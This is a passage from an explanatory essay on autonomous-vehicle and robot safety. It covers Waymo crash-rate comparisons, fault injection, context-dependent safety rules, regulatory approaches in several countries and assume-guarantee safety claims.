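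Waymo's researchers calculate human crash rates from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, a method also used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. They also assume that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

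Waymo has an interest in the result, so a separate analysis is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, but people often don't report a dented bumper to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 159 of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies, including every crash they classed as a "maybe". Of these 159, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver.

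Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Human driving was distributed differently across the four cities, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the 68% figure to about 67%.

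Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the estimate rests on two crashes. The human benchmark for San Francisco covers a wider region that includes Oakland, where Waymo did not operate. That benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71 for the area where its cars drive. Underreporting explains only part of this gap. Waymo's own latest figure for San Francisco, 0.67, is 47% below even the lower benchmark, though that comparison is unfair to Waymo. Its rate is therefore lower than either benchmark, by an amount that depends heavily on which one is used.

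Waymo's advantage in injury crashes comes partly from empty cars, since almost half of its vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the reduction in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Which claims the miles support

Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on surface streets in the cities studied. Waymo's longer record supports the same conclusion for serious injuries, with three crashes where 58 were expected, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

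The safety evidence does not yet extend to deaths. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not publish a separate figure for them. Its cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

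Waymo's cars have since been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist struck a Waymo from behind as it turned off the road to park, landed in front of another car and died. Neither case suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but both belong in the comparison because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If these were Waymo's only two, a fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That result is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

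The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because the same kinds of crash often cause both. But this is an inference, since a system could prevent many ordinary crashes and still have a rare failure that is usually fatal.

Waymo's records are also limited by where its cars have driven. None of its main cities gets much snow. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have prepared separate human crash rates for freeways, but Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too small for a comparison. The totals also combine many software versions, so they reflect average past performance more directly than the performance of the version now on the road.

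The figures are not evidence that other companies' vehicles are safe either. The January article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) was sceptical of robotaxis as a group, and its headline still holds for most operators. Apollo Go announced in February that its vehicles had travelled more than 118 million miles without drivers, but China publishes no crash data. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless the companies volunteer their mileage. In an April letter to the road safety regulator, IIHS (2026) asked for compulsory monthly reporting of mileage by location. A standard that required a measured failure rate would need at least that data.

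Teoh and colleagues note that a vehicle can crash less often than human drivers do and still not be "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and crash counts miss harms such as blocked ambulances. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and uses its crash record later to check that judgement.

### Why a good average hides a bad fallback

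A robotaxi's crash rate mostly reflects ordinary driving, such as keeping its distance and stopping at red lights. The fallback operates rarely, so it can work poorly without changing the crash rate much.

Suppose a robotaxi needs its fallback once in a million miles, and the fallback causes a serious injury once in every 100 uses. Over 271 million miles, that adds about three serious crashes. Waymo's total would rise from three to six, which is still 90% below the human figure. To show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, the company would need 3,000 uses without a failure, which would take 3 billion miles at the assumed rate of use.

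Individual crash reports are more revealing. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was hurt or an airbag inflated. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the 78 appeared to be other people's mistakes. When the Waymo may have contributed, it had nearly always stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

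In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no hard shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. A little over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV swerved to avoid it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

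Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo leaves out crashes without contact with its car because police databases do not count an untouched car as a crashed vehicle, so including them would make the comparison unfair to Waymo. This exclusion is reasonable for comparing ordinary driving, but it leaves out a typical way that a badly chosen stop can hurt someone.

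The following month, a teenager in Arizona climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. Staying still after hitting a person would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise collision, but here it prolonged the harm. Two such cases cannot establish a failure rate, but designers can learn from them which situations their fallback handles badly. These situations arose only after many millions of miles of driving.

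### Causing failures on purpose

Engineers can test a fallback before it is needed through fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce a fault and observe what the machine does. They might unplug a sensor, freeze a camera image or change a value in a computer's memory. Disconnecting the delivery robot's battery cable once would show that the robot stops in the traffic lane.

Less obvious weaknesses are harder to find because most faults do no harm at most moments. A wrong speed reading, for example, may matter only when the car ahead is braking. In 2019 Saurabh Jha and colleagues tested two industrial self-driving systems in simulation, using a program that learned which combinations of fault and traffic situation were likely to be dangerous. The program found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, whereas injecting faults at random for several weeks had found none. A test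 that finds no dangerous faults is therefore weak evidence of safety if the tester chose the faults badly.

Fault injection measures how well the fallback copes once a particular fault has occurred. To get from there to a rate of harm, engineers also need to know how often each fault occurs. If fault *i* occurs *r*ᵢ times per hour and the fallback fails to handle it with probability *q*ᵢ, the total rate of harmful failures is

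*r*₁*q*₁ + *r*₂*q*₂ + *r*₃*q*₃ + …

Tests can estimate each *q*ᵢ, and service records can estimate the *r*ᵢ of common faults. But the sum leaves out any fault that nobody thought of, so the total looks better than it should. New hardware adds to this uncertainty. Jenihhin and colleagues warned in 2019 that existing models of how chips fail were largely unsuited to the defects of the advanced chips that autonomous systems would need.

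Tests that only made components fail would not have revealed the error in the Cruise collision. Engineers could have tested for it by making the software register a frontal impact as a side impact while a person lay under the car, but only if they had thought of that combination beforehand.

Simulation can repeat dangerous situations thousands of times, with small variations, without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the kinds of crash that people cause, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal a new kind that only an automated car would cause, such as dragging someone to the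 kerb.

A simulator is also built on its makers' assumptions. If engineers calculated the robot's stopping distance for dry ground and gave the simulated pavement the same grip, even a million simulated stops would not reveal that the robot needs more room on wet ground. Ullrich and colleagues recommend returning to real-world testing in stages and using each stage to correct both the simulator and the system. A track test with a dummy lying against the front bumper shows how the real lidar performs, including the effects of reflections and blind spots that a simulator may leave out. But each test takes people, equipment and time, so a developer can stage only hundreds of them, while a simulator can run millions.

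## Why general rules depend on context

A track test shows how one machine behaves in one place. The rules in a general standard must also hold in places their writers have never seen, for machines that do not exist yet. IEEE 7009 names no industry, and the two use cases in the 2021 paper about it come from sectors with very different levels of regulation. But the more settings a rule covers, the more likely it is that following the rule will cause harm in one of them.

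### "If in doubt, stop"

Suppose a standard applied the rule "if in doubt, stop" to every mobile robot. The town's delivery robot would stop whenever its sensors gave a reading its software could not interpret.

| Where the robot is | What happens if it stops | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| On a wide pavement | People walk around it | Stop |
| On a level crossing | A train may hit it | Clear the tracks, then stop |
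| In a narrow street, ahead of a fire engine | It delays the crew | Move aside, then stop |

A rule that ignores these differences is wrong on the level crossing and in front of the fire engine. Adding exceptions makes the rule better for the delivery robot but narrower. A hospital robot or a mine drone has no use for an exception for level crossings, and each needs exceptions that the delivery robot does not.

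The list of exceptions is also hard to finish. The delivery robot's list would soon have to include swing bridges, tram lines and the gates of the ambulance station. Exceptions can conflict too, as the rules for fire and derailment did in the Channel Tunnel. If a fire engine comes up behind the robot at a closed level crossing, the robot might have to move onto the tracks to get out of the way.

Even a complete list would fail if the robot could not tell which setting it was in. Let *σ*(*s*) be what the robot detects in setting *s*, and let *A*(*s*) be the set of actions that are acceptably safe there. A rule *r* selects an action from what the robot detects, so it is safe everywhere only if

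*r*(*σ*(*s*)) is in *A*(*s*) for every setting *s*

If two settings look identical to the robot, the rule selects the same action in both. When no action is acceptable in both, the rule must be wrong in one of them. Suppose the robot's cameras and range sensor fail. It has to move if it is on a level crossing missing from its map and a train is approaching, but it has to stay still if it is on a pavement with a toddler in front of it. The robot can't distinguish these cases, however well the committee words the rule. Its designers can only add another sensor or keep it away from level crossings.

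The argument applies to rules that specify what a machine does. It is much weaker against rules about how engineers work, such as a duty to record every fault they find in testing. A rule that is nearly always right is still worth having if somebody deals separately with the exceptions. For example, a delivery robot spends nearly all its time on pavements, so "if in doubt, stop" may be right 9,999 times in 10,000.

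### Acceptable risk varies too

People in two settings may not accept the same risk, even when both settings call for the same action. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that the limit of tolerable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. The same level of risk from a robot could therefore be tolerable for warehouse staff but not for shoppers.

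Dutch law is stricter than British law about industrial sites. A chemical plant in the Netherlands may not expose people in nearby homes to a risk of death above 1 in a million per year. The two countries' rules differ less than their limits do, because British law also requires companies to reduce risks below the limit as far as is reasonably practicable.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the country. In 2023 there was one death for about every 80 million miles of driving in the United States, and one for about every 200 million in Great Britain. Roads and vehicles explain some of this gap, but a standard requiring a car to be "as safe as the average human driver" would allow roughly two and a half times as many deaths per mile in the United States as in Great Britain. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on self-driving cars, includes a draft principle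 that comparisons with people should use data from similar places, and from drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

Good behaviour differs between countries too. German drivers may carefully edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should make way while still obeying traffic signs.

### Deciding before or after the event

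The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a similar problem for laws in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He uses "standard" to mean a vague legal test, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", rather than a technical document such as IEEE 7009. A rule is precise, such as "do not exceed 55 miles per hour". For Kaplow, the difference is that lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards.

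A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to study the subject in advance. A standard costs more to use, because drivers must guess what a court would call reasonable and the court must work it out in each case. In simplified form, if a rule costs *F* more to write and a standard costs *c* more each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases, *n*, satisfies

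*n* > *F*/*c*

Suppose it costs £500,000 to work out a precise rule for how delivery robots should behave on level crossings, and each investigation costs £10,000 less under that rule than under a vague test. The rule pays for itself after 50 investigations. A precise rule for robots that meet escaped cattle probably never would, because such cases are so rare.

Kaplow also distinguishes precision from simplicity. A speed limit is wrong on an icy road because it is simple, but lawmakers could in principle write a rule with as many exceptions as a court would recognise. This is worthwhile for situations that are common and alike, but wasteful for accidents, which differ so much that most of the detailed rules would never apply. Part of the trouble with general rules is therefore the effort of adding detail, which a committee can choose to make where the cases are frequent enough.

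A human driver can judge what is reasonable at the moment of acting, but a robot acts on software that its developer has already written or trained. If a standard sets only a goal, the developer has to turn that goal into specific behaviour before the robot goes into service. A vague standard for machines therefore moves the decision from the standards committee to the developer, and every robot in the fleet then acts on the developer's decision.

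### From general standards to machine-specific ones

Committees write machinery standards at three levels to account for context. ISO 12100, a type A standard, sets out how to assess and reduce risk for any machine. Type B standards each cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines, as ISO 13850 does for emergency stops. Type C standards set detailed requirements for one class of machine, as ISO 10218 does for industrial robots. If a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence for machines built to it.

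ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop either to cut power to the machine's motors at once or to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cut the power. The safer option depends on the machine, so a type C standard may specify one, and otherwise the manufacturer decides through a risk assessment. Both options end with the power off, which suits a humanoid badly. A humanoid can use the controlled stop only if it first gets into a position it can hold without power, as Neura's robot tries to do by folding up. ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced, would set more specific requirements.

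European machinery law has a broader exception for any machine whose risk an emergency stop would not lessen. This can cover machines that nobody has thought of yet, but someone has to judge whether each machine qualifies.

Machine-specific requirements can be precise enough for software to check. Farrell and colleagues describe a case study in which robots work with a human operator in a simulated warehouse. Researchers took limits from standards for robots that work alongside people and wrote a monitor that checked whether an overhead robot kept far enough from the operator.

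This hierarchy leaves the newest machines with only general standards to follow, because a committee can write a good type C standard only after engineers have learned how that class of machine fails. Vehicle regulation has a similar gap. UN expert groups reviewed existing vehicle regulations for their relevance to automated vehicles and concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need further consideration as separate categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

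### Keeping the machine out of difficult settings

Developers can also exclude a setting from the operational design domain instead of adding an exception for it. If the delivery robot never goes near a railway, "if in doubt, stop" needs no exception for level crossings.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Slowing down is a sensible response to a large puddle, but a car can go out of control in deep water.

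Waymo then filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its service on the day of the incident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In May its engineers were still working on a permanent remedy.

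A restriction like this can take effect within hours, long before anyone improves the software. But it works only if somebody predicts which roads will flood and does so before the cars are on them.

### The brake pedal and Zoox's exemption

A standard can avoid many details that depend on the setting by specifying a result instead of a design. American brake rules contain both kinds of requirement, and driverless cars have shown that the ones specifying a result last longer.

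The federal brake standard for cars and light trucks dates from 1995. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that regulators assumed every vehicle would have a human driver and so required a foot pedal. In a car that no human will drive, a pedal adds nothing to safety and may reduce it, because a passenger could press it by accident. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for cars without manual controls.

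Most of the requirements that specify results would stay. Mondaq (2026) reports that every car would have to stop within the same distance as before. For a driverless car, the measurement would start when the computer sends the braking command. The parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope, and would have to stay engaged by mechanical means alone so that a loss of power could not release it. That would also be a good rule for a parked train. Some general rules work almost everywhere because the physical need behind them hardly varies.

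A stopping-distance test, however, measures only how well a car stops after its software triggers a stop, so a car could pass even if its software never does so for a school bus.

A company whose vehicle cannot meet the existing rules can ask for an exemption. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary that makes a robotaxi with no pedals, asked for an exemption from parts of eight federal standards, including those on brakes, windscreen wipers, rear visibility and crash protection (NHTSA, *Zoox*, 2026). NHTSA granted it for two years from 31 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that the exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

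The legal ground for the exemption was that compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Congress wrote this ground into the law, so it evidently accepted that a car can be as safe as others without meeting every rule.

NHTSA has also changed how it sets the conditions of an exemption. In the past it rarely set conditions, and when it did, it wrote one list for a vehicle's whole life. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed terms are often impractical for automated vehicles because their abilities and operating areas change. NHTSA will therefore give Zoox permissions that the agency can revise. This ties the rule more closely to the setting, but it works only if NHTSA notices when the permissions need to change.

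### School buses and roadworks

American drivers going in either direction generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing, but Britain has no such law.

Waymo's cars followed this rule, but they also had a feature meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, similar to the delivery robot's exception for fire engines. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intended to do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the software treated them as holding up the bus.

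Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company corrected the software in November 2025 and decided in December to recall 3,067 vehicles. The corrected software prioritizes staying still for a loading school bus over getting out of its way.

Each rule was reasonable, and the feature for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour. The rules conflicted only when the new software misclassified a loading bus as obstructed. An engineer who had read both rules beforehand might well have approved them.

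Correcting the priorities did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up pupils in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A remote assistant in Michigan, prompted by the car to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A correct rule can still lead to the wrong action if the machine, or the person advising it, misidentifies the situation.

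Waymo had a similar problem on 18 May 2026, when seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Moving into the next lane to avoid a hazard is often right, but not when people are working there. The filing does not separate the two causes, so it is unclear how much correcting the priorities alone would have helped.

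Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and gave construction zones a higher priority. The new software also slows a car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. This precaution works without confirmation that the car is in one, but its effectiveness depends on how well the software detects possible roadworks.

### Emergency services

By July 2026, the national regulator shared the San Francisco fire department's concern about interference with emergency crews. In an open letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to signals such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter gives no count or rate, so it does not show how often this happens or how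 human drivers compare.

These failures need opposite corrections. Making the cars quicker to stop could keep some of them from driving into emergency scenes, but it could also cause more of them to block ambulances when they should move.

NHTSA called the problem a functional insufficiency, a term also used in ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". On Kaplow's reasoning, their frequency is a reason to write precise rules for them, but they also vary a great deal. "Never drive over a fire hose" makes sense at almost any fire, while "get out of the way" requires a different manoeuvre on every street. A committee could write the first rule in advance but would have to leave much of the detail of the second to developers.

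### Four regulatory answers

Regulators in 2026 differed in how much they specified and how much they left to someone's judgement. The United States plans to specify the most. American law requires a federal vehicle standard to be practicable and objective. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies.

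Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. According to the law firm Hunton (2026), NHTSA is helping to fund a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the standards. The agency announced the consortium in July 2026, so its full three years would run past that date.

Britain's draft has ten principles, including that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law, adapt to the weather, interact safely with emergency services and operate only within the limits of their design. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing risk to any group of road users, which is similar to one of Koopman and Widen's constraints. The benchmark is a "careful and competent" human driver, a higher standard than the average driver.

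The British government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of its principles. *Automated vehicles* explains that early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and that human collision records are unreliable in some areas. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The principles avoid these difficulties, but they have no order of priority for cases where they conflict. If a fire engine is behind a self-driving car at a red light, the principle on traffic law requires the car to stay where it is, while the principle on emergency services may favour moving.

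The mandatory national standard that China announced on 4 August 2026 covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, but not automated parking. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), an automated system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over, and must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. Manufacturers must also run simulations, field tests and road tests, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports.

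The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a UN regulation and a linked global technical regulation on 24 June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation was built around a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

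| Approach | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned US tests | Particular behaviours and how to measure them | Behaviour in situations outside the tests | In development |
| British principles | Ten kinds of good behaviour and a benchmark driver | How to measure each, and which comes first in a conflict | Draft, with consultation until 9 September 2026 |
| Chinese standard | A benchmark driver, driver monitoring at Level 3 and kinds of testing | What an attentive driver would do in an unusual situation | In force from 1 July 2027 |
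| UN regulation | A safety case, a safety management system and monitoring in service | Which argument and evidence the manufacturer uses | Adopted, and expected in force in early 2027 |

The United States, China, Japan and Europe all voted for the UN rules. But the US vote does not settle what NHTSA will require domestically, because a safety case that an assessor has to judge is hard to reconcile with the American demand for objective tests. The FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

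### Can anyone enforce a goal?

Critics of goals and principles argue that nobody can enforce them and that manufacturers end up judging themselves. Several made this case to Britain's Department for Transport (DfT), which received 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. DfT's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports complaints that the approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, with too little independent scrutiny. Some respondents compared it unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and the regulation of medicines. Others thought "absence of unreasonable risk" might be too vague to apply.

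These critics were a minority. Of the 53 people and organisations that answered a question about using the principles before deployment, 23% disagreed with the government's account and 45% agreed. But the respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure wider opinion.

The school bus incidents give the critics some support. Waymo received 12 citations under a clear rule that makes it illegal to pass a loading school bus, whether or not a child is near the road. Under a goal such as "no worse than human drivers", a developer might have had a defence, since people also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall, and in Austin five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo. This defence would be harder to make under Britain's "careful and competent" benchmark, because a careful driver would stop for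 the bus.

A goal also needs an outsider to judge whether a company has met it, and companies may resist outside assessment. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary federal oversight programme that included independent assessors. Mondaq reports that the agency expected few companies to join and that commenters had raised concerns about the assessors' role. The US National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be compulsory.

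Precise tests can mislead. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Even without cheating, a robotaxi developer could produce a car that does better in a test than on the road if it concentrated its work on the situations in the test. If the test uses a fire engine that approaches from behind on a two-lane road, a car may pass the test and still block a fire engine that comes out of a side street.

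However, regulators can sometimes enforce a vague goal. No federal vehicle standard specifies how a car must drive around a school bus, but NHTSA opened an investigation into the Waymo incidents in October 2025, using its power over defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague legal test in Kaplow's sense. Waymo filed its recall less than two months later.

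## What a design standard can deliver

Under a conditional guarantee, a specified harm happens no more often than a stated rate, with a stated level of confidence, as long as the system stays within a stated operational design domain and fault hypothesis and the named assumptions hold. The guarantee covers only the faults and settings it lists, so it is compatible with the fact that no developer can honestly promise that a robot will fail safely in every setting.

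### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The logic of conditional guarantees comes from computer science, where researchers wanted to prove things about large programs one part at a time. Each part gets a contract, like those for DNV's autonomous ferry, with assumptions *A* and a guarantee *G*. The part satisfies its contract if

*A* ⇒ *G*

meaning that the guarantee holds whenever all the assumptions do. Contracts can form a chain. If one part satisfies *A* ⇒ *B* and another satisfies *B* ⇒ *G*, the two together satisfy *A* ⇒ *G*.

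In McGeorge and Glomsrud's analysis of the ferry, the sensing system guarantees the obstacle data the motion planner needs. The planner guarantees a safe next position, and a third system moves the ferry there. The planner also assumes a valid route, which the company deploying the ferry must guarantee, so a contract can bind people as well as software.

McGeorge and Glomsrud first tried to write a single assurance case for the ferry's navigation, but it needed too many steps, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other their designs. With contracts, an assessor can ask whether a part's guarantee could fail even though all its assumptions are true, and whether an assumption could be false even though the part responsible for it has kept its guarantee. The low kayak would be an example of the second problem if the sensing system guaranteed data only on obstacles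 above 30 centimetres while the planner assumed data on all of them.

A developer can make almost any guarantee true by assuming enough. For example, a guarantee that a robot never hits anyone is true if it assumes that nobody comes near the robot, but that assumption makes the guarantee useless.

Contracts can also be circular, with each relying on the other's guarantee. Suppose the delivery robot's planner keeps the speed low as long as the camera detects the kerb, and the camera detects the kerb as long as the speed is low. These contracts alone don't prove that either guarantee holds, because both could be false at once. Engineers can fix this by showing that both guarantees hold at step 0, when the robot is standing still, and that if both hold at step *k*, they also hold at step *k* + 1. It follows that both hold at every step.

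### A claim for the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot's designers add a small second battery, so that it can still reach the kerb if the main battery cable works loose on a crossing. They might then make this claim:

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Roads with a 20 mph limit in the mapped district, in daylight, without snow or ice |
| Fault hypothesis | At most one fault per crossing, from a list that includes a loose main battery cable, a failed motor, a frozen camera image and a lost radio link |
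| Assumptions | Kerb ramps are where the map shows them; drivers stay below 30 mph; the operator approves a crossing only when the gap in traffic is long enough |
| Harm | A collision on the road that injures someone |
| Rate | No more than one in a million crossings |
| Confidence | 95% |

If each of the 50 robots crosses 100 roads a day, the fleet makes 5,000 crossings a day. At the maximum rate of one injury per million crossings, it would injure almost two people a year, and the council might ask for a lower rate. By the rule of three, the company needs 3 million crossings without an injury to support the claim that the fleet stays below the original maximum. That would take 600 days with unchanged software.

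Water from a leaking pipe freezes overnight at one junction, and the robot slides into the traffic lane with its wheels locked. The claim may still be true, but it no longer applies because the robot is outside its operational design domain. Its 3 million crossings on ice-free roads are not evidence of how it behaves on ice. The company would need a separate claim about how the robot detects ice and what it does next.

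Suppose the main cable works loose when the second battery is already flat. The road and the weather are as the claim requires, but the fault hypothesis, that only one fault occurs at a time, is false. If the cable works loose once in 100,000 crossings and the second battery is flat 1% of the time, the two faults coincide once in 10 million crossings, assuming they are independent. Even if every such stop injured someone, the injury rate from these stops would be only a tenth of the permitted rate. But if nobody checks the second battery and it is flat a fifth of the time, the faults coincide once in 500,000 crossings, and these stops alone could cause injuries at twice the permitted rate. The designers can therefore reasonably assume one fault at a time only if the robot tests its second battery often.

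Roadworks have removed the ramp on the far side of the road, so the robot's map is out of date. The robot reaches a kerb it cannot climb and stops in the lane, even though it has no fault and the weather is good. In this case an assumption behind the claim is false, and the claim does not make anyone responsible for keeping it true. The company might therefore arrange for the council to report roadworks a day in advance.

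A council also needs to know how often the conditions fail. If *r* is the guaranteed rate, *a* the chance that some condition is false during a crossing, and *q* the chance of an injury when one is, then

overall injury rate ≤ *r* + *a·q*

Suppose a condition fails once in 10,000 crossings, or about once every two days across the fleet, and one in 100 of those failures injures someone. Then *a·q* is one in a million, and the overall limit is twice the guaranteed rate.

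### What a standard can require directly

A standard can require the developer to write down such a claim and support it, but it cannot make the claim true. Many safety standards cost money to read, but the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E (2012), is free. So is UN Regulation 157 on lane-keeping cars, which is binding law in the countries that apply it but reads much like a technical standard.

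A design standard can give everyone on a project a shared vocabulary. Under MIL-STD-882E, a "catastrophic" outcome includes death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A project needs formal approval to use other definitions, so a supplier can't decide on its own to reserve the word for accidents that kill several people.

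MIL-STD-882E also sets a minimum level of analysis based on how much control the software has. In the top category, software controls potentially dangerous hardware and nobody can step in to prevent an accident. If such software could kill someone, its developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing, even if the software has a clean record in service.

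UN Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to declare how far ahead the car can detect other road users, which must be at least 46 metres for a car that drives itself at up to 60 km/h. Independent testers then check whether the car detects road users at the declared distance. The car must also keep a time-stamped record of events such as a demand that the driver take over, a severe failure or the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre. After a crash, investigators can use this record, rather than the driver's memory, to establish whether the system was driving.

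MIL-STD-882E requires a hazard log, which makes decisions traceable. For each hazard, the log records the estimated risk, the measures chosen, the evidence that they work and the acceptance of any remaining risk. If the delivery robot's battery cable worked loose on a crossing, an investigator could check whether the company had overlooked this hazard or accepted it. Careless engineers can keep a log badly, but Haddon-Cave could at least count the hazards that BAE Systems had left open in the Nimrod's safety case.

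### Duties once the machine is in service

Ullrich and colleagues describe two remedies for an assumption that fails in service. The developer can narrow the range of use until the assumption holds again, or change the system so that it no longer depends on the assumption. After the robot gets stuck at the missing ramp, the company could close that crossing to the fleet at once and later train the robots to check for a ramp before they leave the opposite kerb.

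Suppose robots use that crossing 40 times in a ten-hour day and the roadworks last two weeks. Without reporting, the fleet would encounter the missing ramp up to 560 times. If the first robot reports it and the company closes the crossing within an hour, the number falls to about four. But monitoring cannot protect anyone the first robot injures, and it helps little with dangers that never recur in the same form.

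Software can check some assumptions continuously. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, including choosing the best point to grasp and avoiding collisions. Monitors running alongside the software detected faults that the engineers had injected. Experiments on a physical testbed also exposed hardware limits affecting requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

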